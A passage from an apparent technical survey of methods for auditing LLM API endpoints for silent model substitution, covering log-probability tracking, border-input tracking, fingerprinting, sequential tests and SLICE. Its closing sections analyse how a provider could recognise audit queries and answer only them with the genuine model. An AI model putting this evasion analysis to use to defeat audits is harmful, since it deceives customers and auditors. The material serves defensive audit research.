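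Wang and colleagues were also testing their own method against competitors, but their findings agree with those of Fang and colleagues on how easily a prompt distorts the results of Model Equality Testing. When they gave six models an agent framework's instructions to make one call from a fixed list of tools, AgentProv falsely rejected two of the models, while the other tests falsely rejected four and six. AgentProv accepted the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B but rejected the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B.

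AgentProv's robustness requires more queries. A full audit takes 1,000 calls, four times as many as Model Equality Testing used in its main experiments, although it still costs less than a dollar. With a smaller budget, accuracy depends on how the auditor divides the calls. With 100 calls, ten tasks repeated ten times separated 92% of the pairs, but twenty tasks repeated five times separated only 66%. For Parikh's one-word questions, using more questions with fewer repetitions worked better. The difference is probably because AgentProv has to estimate the distribution of choices within each task and Parikh's method does not.

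AgentProv is also weak against partial substitution. The audit detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered 60% of the requests sent to GPT-4o, but not when it answered 50%. The method works only for models that can call tools.

On nine live endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one. Five of the nine billed for extra tokens, which suggests hidden prompts. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only Llama-3.2-3B, which had the most extra tokens. This is consistent with hidden prompts causing many of the rejections by text-based tests, but nobody outside the hosting companies knows which models were running, so AgentProv may have missed some changes.

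### What a flag establishes: the KBF field audit

In their field audit of relays, Fang and colleagues report individual results for 28 endpoints on six platforms. KBF flagged seven:

| Platform | Advertised model | Mismatch rate | Genuine model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | GLM-4.7 | 17.4% | 4.6% |
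| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Each flag means that the endpoint contradicted the stored answers more often than the reference's own inconsistency would explain. Chance is unlikely to explain all the flags, though it could explain one of the weaker results. At a 5% false alarm rate, 28 honest endpoints would produce between one and two false alarms on average.

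The evidence for substitution is strongest on Platform 5. In a separate test with four models, a different model's answers contradicted between 21% and 56% of the genuine model's, and the mismatch rates of both Claude endpoints on this platform fall within that range. An ordinary wrapper is unlikely to explain these rates. When Fang and colleagues questioned models inside a coding agent that added about 30 kilobytes of instructions, the mismatch rate stayed near 5%. A fault affecting the whole relay is also unlikely, because the same platform's GPT-5.4 endpoint had a mismatch rate of 1.6%, the same as the reference's. Even so, the audit does not show which model answered or whether anyone intended to deceive customers.

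The two lowest rates are much harder to interpret. The threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8%, so both endpoints only just exceeded it. The relay might have served Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model that gives similar answers. Or it might have diverted some requests. Sending a tenth of them to whatever answered on Platform 5 would produce a rate of about 8.7%. A prompt that encourages rounding could have the same result, as could chance. Fang and colleagues measured these two endpoints only once, but checked the Claude endpoints on Platforms 1 and 5 in three separate rounds.

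The verdict also depends on the size of the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2 on Platform 1 passed with a mismatch rate of 8.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 on Platform 2 failed with a slightly lower rate of 8.2%. The DeepSeek reference contained 364 questions and the Opus reference 681, so the audit needed a larger excess to reach significance for DeepSeek.

Fang and colleagues describe KBF as a tool for deciding which endpoints to investigate further. They recommend repeating a failed audit with questions the provider has not seen, and seeking provider logs or independent confirmation of where the requests went. An auditor can also compare an endpoint's billed tokens with those of other hosts, but extra tokens alone do not indicate substitution. Parikh found 19 endpoints that billed more than their peers, and 15 of them still identified as the advertised model.

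## Repeated checks: frequency, delay and accumulated false alarms

An audit's verdict covers only the hours in which the auditor collected the replies, while customers may use the endpoint for months. Checking more often shortens the time before the auditor notices a change, but it also costs more, sends the provider more calls and raises the probability of at least one false alarm.

### What frequency buys

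Suppose an auditor runs a check every T hours, each check has power p, and the provider changes the model at a random moment. If the checks miss the change independently of one another, the average delay before one of them detects it is

T · (1/p − ½)

A weekly check with 95% power takes 3.9 days on average to detect a change, while an hourly check with only 30% power takes 2.8 hours. A weak test can therefore be the better choice if it uses few enough queries to run often and the auditor can control its false alarms.

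Frequency matters even more when a fault comes and goes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform by September 16. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

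An outside auditor's chances would have depended heavily on the date. Suppose, generously, that 80% of the misrouted replies were tells, meaning replies that the correctly routed model would almost never give. The earlier formula for counting tells then gives 24 calls for 95% power at the peak, but 469 in the first weeks. If only 10% of the misrouted replies were tells, the auditor would have needed 188 calls at the peak and 3,745 in the first weeks. A weekly check could have fallen on August 28, just before the rise, and on September 4, the day of the fix. With 24 calls, the August 28 check would have had a 14% chance of returning at least one tell.

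Daily checks of the same size would have added up to 576 calls before August 29, with a 98% chance of at least one tell among them. Each check alone would probably have found nothing, so an auditor would have had to combine the results. The calls would also have had to come from separate sessions, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server. The chance of detection also depended on the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where even a daily audit would almost certainly have missed it.

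Users complained in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic attributes the problem entirely to bugs and has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### How false alarms add up

Hourly checks for a year amount to 8,760 tests. If the endpoint never changes and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the expected number of false alarms is

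8,760 × 0.05 = 438

An hourly test at the 5% level has a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm on the first day. Real changes are much rarer. One large monitoring study, described below, found fewer than one suspected change per endpoint per year. At that rate, an auditor who investigated every alarm would find a real change about once in 500 investigations.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% among the 8,760 tests, which leaves about 0.0000057 for each. When the audit compares averages, the number of calls is proportional to (z_α + z_δ)², as in the earlier budget formula. The stricter threshold raises z_α from 1.64 to 4.39, so each check needs only about 3.4 times as many calls for the same 95% power. A test that judges significance by shuffling replies between samples also needs at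 least 175,200 shuffles to reach such a small p-value, but shuffling requires no queries.

Alternatively, the auditor can raise an alarm only after several failures in a row. If the checks are independent, requiring two reduces the 438 false alarms to about 22 a year, and requiring three reduces them to about one. This delays detection by an extra hour or two, and by more if the test often misses a real change. But checks that share a reference are not independent. With the unlucky reference in the earlier example, which raised the false-positive rate to 22%, an unchanged endpoint would still fail twice in a row about 420 times a year.

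### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced each check to a single short call. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Every hour, the auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that offer them return between 5 and 20.
2. For each token, the auditor averages the log probability over the latest 24 replies and over the 24 replies before those. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
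3. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. The auditor flags a change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent mean, which the auditor calculates over 100 values.

Averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. An S of 1.0 means the typical token on the list has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The second condition prevents an endpoint that always fluctuates widely from triggering constant alarms.

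Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hours. Testing each endpoint every hour with a 5% false-positive rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. Their rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

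Controlled tests give a better idea of how sensitive log probability tracking is. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise, and compared ten replies from each version with ten from the original. The statistic was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 67% for Model Equality Testing, which compares longer passages of text. Model Equality Testing reliably detected deletions only when about half the weights were missing, while log probability tracking needed only about one in a thousand to be missing.

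At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 with log probability tracking, which makes one call each time, and $146 with Model Equality Testing, which makes 25 longer calls each time.

Even with hourly calls, the auditor may not learn of a change for many hours. S rises as the new model's replies fill the window of recent replies, and it peaks 24 hours after the change, when the older window still contains only the previous model's replies. A large change may push S over the threshold sooner. S then falls as the new model's replies fill the older window too, so the monitor will not later catch a change it missed at first. It could also miss a model that drifts slowly over several weeks, or a provider that substitutes a cheaper model at the same hours every day, since both 24-hour windows would then contain the same share of substituted replies. Such a provider might trigger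 an alarm only when the daily substitution began.

The method also requires log probabilities, which only 164 of 710 endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned. Providers can make the method more expensive even if they still return log probabilities. On September 24, 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

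### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

Most endpoints return only text, so detecting small changes in probability takes many replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this by using border inputs, prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. They call the method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

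To choose a token, a model first gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. If only two tokens compete and the gap between their logits is g, the model picks the leading one at temperature T with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the two most likely tokens have tied logits, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. At a temperature of 0.01, a slight change to the model that opens a gap of 0.05 between the logits raises the leading token's probability from 50% to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same change would have no visible effect, because the leading token would appear practically every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ability to detect a small change grows without limit on a tied prompt and disappears on any other.

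Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. They are common enough in practice, probably because models calculate with rounded numbers and because their logits fluctuate from one request to the next. The auditor finds them by trial and error:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the endpoint three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
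3. At every check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the answers with the recorded shares.

The comparison uses the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares), averaged over the five prompts. If the recorded answers are split evenly between two options and the model now always gives one of them, the distance is 0.5.

With only three replies per prompt, random variation can look like a change in the model. On an evenly split prompt, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with a probability of 25%. The probability of this happening on all five prompts in the same check is about 1 in 1,000, so it would still happen eight or nine times in a year of hourly checks. In their trial on live services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and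 then above it for at least four days. This rule nearly eliminates such false alarms, but the auditor learns of a change four days late and misses any fault that lasts less than four days.

The trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the study of log probabilities. The trial was short and used only inexpensive endpoints, so the difference may not mean much.

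At the average price of these endpoints, hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year, and finding the border inputs costs less than half a cent. At GPT-4.1's prices, the checks would cost $2.20 a year. In tests on deliberately altered models, B3IT ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 90% of the time at that price. Model Equality Testing needed $67 a year to reach 88%.

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the auditor has to search again for each model and probably after each change. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints and found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens.

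### Comparing fingerprints of 800 replies

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It needs many more replies, 800 for each fingerprint, with several for each prompt. The monitor normally collects a new fingerprint every few hours. Collecting one usually takes about ten minutes but can take several hours if the provider limits the rate of requests.

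The monitor keeps only the first token of each reply and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar tokens near one another. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old and new fingerprints:

2 × average distance between an old and a new vector − average distance between two old vectors − average distance between two new vectors

As with the distance in Model Equality Testing, the result is close to zero if nothing has changed. The monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and computes a p-value by the same kind of shuffling. It accumulates evidence from every comparison since the first fingerprint, the baseline, rather than raising an alarm for a single low p-value. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

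Leshin and colleagues tested this on a model running on their own machine, with a fingerprint every hour. The monitor detected switches to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the first fingerprint after each change. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 replies, because no single comparison was convincing and the monitor had to add up evidence from many. It raised no false alarms, but the tests ran on one machine without the changing load of a commercial service.

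On live services, results for the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct varied widely between hosts. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra was flagged as a change, while none from Moonshot, the model's developer, was. When almost every check raises an alarm, the auditor learns that the host is inconsistent but cannot pick out a real switch of models. In December, the monitor correctly flagged a change at the host Parasail, although no one had substituted a model. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

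### Low price, high visibility

The table compares the monitors over a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The Stability Monitor row assumes one fingerprint every four hours, and its developers do not give a price.

| Monitor | Calls per check | Schedule | Calls per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | Hourly | 8,760 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | 15 | Hourly | 131,400 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | Hourly | 219,000 | $146 |
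| Stability Monitor | 800 | Every four hours | 1,752,000 | not given |

B3IT makes 60% as many calls as Model Equality Testing for 1.5% of the cost. On the cheaper endpoints in the live trial, its 131,400 calls would cost about $0.50. A daily check of Claude Opus 4.6 with KBF, the method based on obscure facts, would cost about $88 a year but need only about 25,000 calls, because each call contains up to ten questions.

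An auditor who looks only at the bill could easily overlook this difference. With five prompts, the hourly B3IT schedule sends each one 26,280 times a year, and each is a single token that few customers would have reason to send. An audit can therefore be conspicuous even if its price is low, though this does not show whether a provider would notice it.

A cheap monitor can also be used to decide when to run a more thorough audit, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for log probability tracking. A KBF check, for example, would add only a few dozen calls after each alarm.

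### Deciding at any moment

An ordinary test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An auditor who repeats the test after every reply and stops at the first significant result will eventually flag practically every honest endpoint. Sequential tests let the auditor check after every reply without inflating the false-positive rate.

One way to build such a test is to treat each reply as a bet against the endpoint's honesty. In the earlier example, the genuine model picks 7 in 80% of calls and the cheaper model picks 3 in 80%. The auditor starts with one dollar of imaginary money, multiplies it by 4 whenever the reply is a 3, and divides it by 4 whenever the reply is a 7. (The 4 is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, 80% to 20%.) If the endpoint is honest, the average multiplier is

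0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1

so the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. A multiplier that is never negative and averages at most 1 for an honest endpoint is called an e-value. Ville's inequality states that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α dollars is then at most α, however long the auditor continues. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor flags the endpoint at 20 dollars.

In this example, the money passes 20 dollars when there have been three more 3s than 7s, which brings it to 64 dollars. An honest endpoint has a 1.6% chance of ever reaching 64 dollars, even over millions of calls. The cheaper model reaches it after five calls on average.

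This guarantee is less useful when the endpoint is honest at first and changes later. After 100 honest calls, the auditor has typically lost almost everything and would have to win it all back after the change before raising an alarm. The CUSUM chart solves this by not letting the score fall below its starting point. Statisticians have used it in quality control since the 1950s, and Chauvin and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to their own alarm rule. Here the auditor adds 1 point for each 3 and subtracts 1 for each 7, but keeps the score at zero if it would become negative. The chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the auditor chooses the threshold to set the average wait before one occurs. The table shows the exact averages for this example, with one call an hour.

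| Alarm at | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after full substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 135 hours (about 6 days) | 4.5 hours |
| 5 points | 2,265 hours (about 3 months) | 7.8 hours |
| 8 points | 145,620 hours (about 17 years) | 12.8 hours |

Accepting about eight more hours of delay makes false alarms roughly a thousand times rarer. For partial substitution, the auditor would need different points for each reply, and the delay would be longer because few replies come from the substitute.

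Stability Monitor also uses e-values, which it derives from its p-values. The guarantee for a running product of e-values requires each new e-value to average at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. This requirement may not hold when every fingerprint is compared with the same baseline, because an unusual baseline shifts all the p-values in the same direction.

### SLICE: a running estimate of the routing fraction

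Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, avoid the problem of a shared baseline by collecting fresh reference replies at every step. Their method is a general one for statistical models that researchers can simulate but cannot write down as a formula, and one of their examples is an endpoint that diverts a fraction ε of its requests. The auditor begins with 101 candidate values of ε between 0 and 1 and gradually rules them out:

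1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule for each candidate, using only earlier replies. The rule gives a high score to replies that are more likely under the auditor's current best guess of ε than under that candidate.
2. The auditor sends one query to the suspect endpoint.
3. The auditor collects ten new replies from the genuine model and ten from the suspected substitute, and mixes them to produce ten replies that an endpoint with the candidate's ε might have given.
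4. The e-value for the candidate is 11 times the suspect reply's score, divided by the sum of the scores of all 11 replies.
5. The auditor multiplies each candidate's e-values over time and rules out the candidate when the product reaches 10, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%.

If a candidate is the true value, the suspect's reply and the ten reference replies all come from the same distribution. Each then accounts for 1/11 of the total score on average, so the e-value averages exactly 1. This is true for any scoring rule, so a poor rule makes the audit slower but does not add false alarms. The candidates that remain form a confidence sequence, a range that the auditor can check after any reply. The auditor detects substitution once ε = 0 is no longer among them.

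Cortinovis and colleagues tried this with real replies from Qwen3-8B mixed with replies from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, using two prompts from IRIS, the audit based on random numbers. With the prompt for eight random digits, the median number of queries needed to rule out ε = 0 was 30 when 5% of requests went to the smaller model, 15 at 10%, 8 at 20% and 5 at 30%. Halving the fraction roughly doubled the number of queries, as expected when an auditor counts telltale replies. The sequence wrongly excluded the true fraction at some point in at most 8% of runs, within the permitted 10%. IRIS's ordinary confidence interval, which is meant for a fixed sample size, did so in more than 10% of runs when the researchers recalculated it after every reply.

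These query counts are probably too low for other pairs of models, because this pair was easy to tell apart. The smaller model answered the digit prompt with "0123456789" 95% of the time, and the larger one never did in 28,000 replies. The counts are also medians, so half the runs took longer, and a budget for 95% power would have to be larger.

SLICE needs 20 reference replies for every query to the suspect endpoint, so a year of hourly queries would require 175,200 of them. The auditor also has to know the likely substitute and have access to the genuine model elsewhere, so the method can't be used to audit a developer's own API for a closed model. This version of the method assumes that ε stays constant. In the Anthropic fault, the affected share rose twentyfold within a month, and the earlier weeks of nearly normal replies would have counted as evidence against the higher share. To follow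 such a change, an auditor would have to restart the sequence periodically and divide the permitted error rate among the restarts.

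## Whether a provider can recognise audit traffic

An auditor who checks an endpoint for months leaves the provider a long record of queries. The provider can look for signs of an audit in the content of each request and in the account's behaviour over time, including the volume and timing of its calls, repeated prompts and very short replies.

A provider that wants to answer audit queries with the genuine model has to recognise them before it replies. It can sometimes recognise a query by its content on the first call, but an account's pattern of queries becomes clear only after many calls, and by then the provider may have answered some of them with a cheaper model.

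### Coding tasks written for an audit

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a provider could recognise an audit from its wording. The method audits coding agents, services in which a language model reads, edits and runs code for a developer. The auditor gives the agent programming tasks through the same kind of software that other customers use, so the requests have the usual format, but the text of the tasks might reveal the audit.

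The audits drew on three sets of tasks. Lu and colleagues wrote the first set themselves and built the second from EvalPlus, a public coding benchmark. The third was 506 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 11 open-source projects. Lu and colleagues then assumed that the provider had obtained some earlier audits and trained a simple text classifier to tell these from ordinary coding requests. The ordinary requests were 20,532 issues from open-source projects and 4,012 requests from real chatbot conversations. In every test, they set the classifier to flag 1% of ordinary requests by mistake.

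With only ten leaked audits, the classifier recognised 99.6% to 100% of the audits in the first two sets. It also recognised audits based on task templates that were not in its training data, so an auditor would probably gain little by writing new tasks in the same style.

On the real issues, by contrast, the classifier caught at most 1.1% of the audit tasks, about as many as it would have caught by flagging 1% of requests at random. It had to pick them out from 1,599 other issues in the same 11 projects. More leaked audits hardly helped. The classifier ranked an audit task above an ordinary issue 51.8% of the time with ten leaked audits and 53.6% of the time with 300, where guessing would give 50%.

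An audit that uses real text can still be easier to recognise when the ordinary requests come from other projects. In that case, the same ranking figure rose to between 81% and 98%, because the classifier had learned the vocabulary of the audited projects. An audit that uses issues from a web framework could therefore stand out at a service whose customers mostly write scientific software.

The provider in this experiment starts with leaked audits. These may not be hard to get, because several of the methods described earlier use published prompts, such as LLMmap's eight queries.

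### Natural wording when the provider has no examples

A test from the previous year suggests that natural language can hide an audit. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) studied ownership fingerprints, signals that a developer trains into an open-weight model before releasing it. The developer can later query a suspicious service to check whether it runs the model in breach of its license. The operator of that service has the same motive to recognise these queries as a provider that substitutes models has to recognise an audit.

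They compared three kinds of fingerprint. The first uses random strings as queries. The second uses general questions, and the developer has taught the model particular wrong answers to them. The third, their own, uses ordinary queries in French, and the model's replies contain a statistical watermark.

Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose language model, to classify whether each query belonged to a fingerprint check. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of 1,000 ordinary instructions. It detected the queries made of random strings but missed every query from the two methods that use natural language.

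This result probably differs from the coding result because Lu and colleagues gave their classifier ten examples of the audits it had to find, while Gloaguen and colleagues gave their judge only a general instruction, worded to avoid flagging genuine queries. The synthetic coding tasks were also readable text, but the classifier still found nearly all of them. Natural wording therefore seems to protect an audit from a provider that does not know what to look for. If the provider has examples, the auditor also needs ordinary traffic that closely resembles the audit.

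Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends partly on the operator not knowing which language carries the signal. An operator that knew could block all French queries, but this would turn away its French-speaking customers. The judge also read each query separately, so the test did not examine whether sending 1,000 French queries to the same service, as a full check does, would attract attention.

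### Why a sensitive probe tends to stand out

Auditors choose probes that are highly sensitive to changes in the model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sensitivity makes the probes easier to recognise.

They consider an owner who hands an image classifier to a hosting company and wants to know whether the company has altered it. The service returns only the most likely label for each image. The owner probes the service with images whose labels change easily when someone modifies the model.

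Let T be a distribution of possible modifications, and let s(x) be the probability that the label of image x changes under a modification drawn from T. The excess sensitivity Δ is the average of s over the probes minus its average over ordinary images. The theorem states that

total variation distance between probes and ordinary images ≥ |Δ|

best balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of probes that a detector flags and the share of ordinary images that it lets through, so random guessing gives 50%.

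A simple detector shows why this must be true. Suppose the provider keeps the original model and one modified copy, and flags any image the two label differently. For one probing method, SDBF, this would flag 49.4% of probes and 7.1% of ordinary images. That gives a balanced accuracy of 71.1%, which the best possible detector must at least match.

The proof makes no assumption about how the auditor builds the probes or what kind of model is under test. It does assume that probes and ordinary inputs are drawn from two fixed distributions, and the size of Δ depends on which modifications T contains. The probes from another method, SSF, were clearly more sensitive than ordinary images to two of the six kinds of modification tested, and slightly less sensitive to the other four. The theorem does not guarantee that a provider will find a good detector. The simple detector above requires access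 to the original model and a second calculation for every request. A host could do this with its own copy of the model, but a relay would have to pay for an extra call each time.

Hoque and colleagues tested how well practical detectors do by training classifiers to recognise the probes of five methods. They used three types of image model and three datasets, with 30 modified versions of each of the nine combinations. The table compares the theorem's minimum with the share of probes that these classifiers recognised.

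| Probing method | Excess sensitivity (Δ) | Minimum balanced accuracy | Recognised, method known | Recognised, method unknown but in the training data | Recognised, method absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IBSF | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 54.4% |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 96.1% | 90.8% | 65.7% |
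| SSF | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.0% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.8% of ordinary images on average. Keeping the method secret helped only when its probes differed from those the provider had trained on. Secrecy did not protect SDBF, IBSF or SSF, whose probes have much in common.

SSF has the smallest excess sensitivity, but the classifiers recognised almost all of its probes. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of this detectability comes from traces of how the methods generate images. An auditor might be able to remove those traces, but cannot reduce detectability below the theorem's minimum without losing sensitivity.

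When they hid the probes better, the probes became less sensitive to changes in the model. In one setup, they made the model's uncertainty about MiSentry's probes closer to its uncertainty about ordinary images. Recognition fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the share of labels that changed when the model was modified also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. They then designed MAZE, a new method with stricter constraints. Their classifiers recognised 60.5% of its queries, a figure that was low partly because MAZE had failed to alter about a quarter of the images and sent them unchanged. Among the altered images, recognition was 76.4%, and labels changed 7.19% of the time, barely more than the 7.10% for ordinary images.

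All these tests used image classifiers. The inequality should also hold for language models, because its proof works for any sensitivity measure with values between 0 and 1. It would apply, for example, to border inputs, which Chauvin and colleagues choose because they are sensitive to slight changes.

Auditors of language models may be able to avoid this problem, however. An ordinary prompt can yield hundreds of tokens that already contain evidence about the model, whereas an ordinary image yields a single label. The rank-based test uses real user prompts, each sent once, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as robust to adversarial providers by design. If an auditor draws prompts from the same distribution as customers do, the probes have no excess sensitivity, and the theorem does not guarantee that the provider can detect them better than by guessing. Matching that distribution is difficult,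 as the vocabulary of the coding projects showed.

### When one request in a thousand is an audit

Audit calls are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly ordinary requests. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 come from an audit. If a classifier flags 99.6% of the audit calls and 1% of the other requests, it flags 996 audit calls and 9,990 ordinary requests, so only about 9% of the flagged requests come from the audit.

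That is far too imprecise to justify suspending accounts. The provider would flag about ten ordinary requests for every audit call it caught, and the customers who sent them would complain.

But a provider that only wants to pass audits can answer every flagged request with the genuine model. Customers flagged by mistake get the model they paid for, so they have no reason to complain. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, diverting every request to it saves 90% of running costs. Serving all 10,986 flagged requests from the genuine model lowers the saving to 89%.

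Even a poor detector could be worth running on these terms. At the PublicCheck rates in the table's last column, the provider would catch 544 of the 1,000 audit calls, wrongly flag about 31,000 ordinary requests (3.1%), and still save about 87%. By contrast, the classifier that looked for real issues from the same projects would catch at most 11 of the 1,000 calls.

### What an account shows over time

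A provider that can link an auditor's calls can combine weak signals across them, just as the auditor does. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of audit calls and 1% of ordinary ones, and the provider singles out any account with at least ten flags in 250 calls. If the flags are independent, about 1 in 4,000 ordinary accounts would be singled out, and about 1 in 8,000 accounts that send only audit calls would be missed.

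In practice, flags on requests from the same ordinary account are unlikely to be independent. A company that uses a model to sort support tickets may send thousands of nearly identical requests, and the classifier may flag all of them or none. Errors would then fall mostly on customers with automated traffic, and the false-positive rate for accounts could be much higher than in the example.

Published audits differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves. The table assumes daily checks with the same prompts for a year.

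| Method | Different prompts | Uses of each prompt per check | Uses of each prompt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay test by Miao | 5 | 50 | 18,250 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 10 | 3,650 |
| B3IT | 5 | 3 | 1,095 |
| LLMmap | 8 | 1 | 365 |
| KBF (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 224 | 1 | 365 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 1 | 365 |

Miao describes the relay test's probes as semantically simple. A single request to choose from a few options need not suggest an audit, but the same question asked fifty times may look odd.

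The frequency of checks also matters. If a provider has a probability h of noticing each check, the probability that it notices at least one of c checks is

1 − (1 − h)^c

With h = 1% and daily checks, this comes to 97% over a year. The next table gives other illustrative values, since nobody knows the true value of h.

| Chance of notice per check | Weekly checks for a year | Daily checks for a year | Hourly checks for a year |
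|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 97% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 31% | 99.98% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 58% |

The formula assumes that each check gives the provider an independent chance to notice the audit. Checks that share prompts or an account break this assumption, so the true risk of detection may be lower or higher.

The chance of notice over the whole year is lower if the provider judges only the wording and the auditor always sends the same prompts, because a classifier that misses them on the first day will probably miss them on the 365th. In the extreme case, where the classifier gives the same result every day, the chance stays at 1%.

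A provider is more likely to notice an audit if it keeps a record of the account, because each check then makes the next one easier to notice. Suppose the chance of noticing a check starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every check. The provider will more likely than not have noticed the audit by the 12th check, and there is a 99% chance that it will have noticed within a month of daily checks. If each check instead had an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the probability after 12 checks would be only 11%.

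Once a provider has identified one check, it can also search its logs for earlier ones and use them as examples for a classifier to detect later ones. Ten daily checks would give it as many leaked audits as Lu and colleagues needed to recognise nearly every synthetic coding task.

### What developers say they monitor

Some developers have described how they monitor their APIs for distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but developers try to stop competitors from using it to copy their models. Like an auditor, a distiller sends many structured queries and records the replies.

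In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which an auditor would exceed by running three of the 250-call relay tests. The number per account may have varied widely, but the average suggests that Anthropic did not identify most of the accounts by volume alone.

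According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy Model* (2026), Anthropic also found that the accounts' prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. It traced the campaigns to particular developers through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators. It has also built classifiers and what it calls behavioral fingerprinting systems to find similar traffic.

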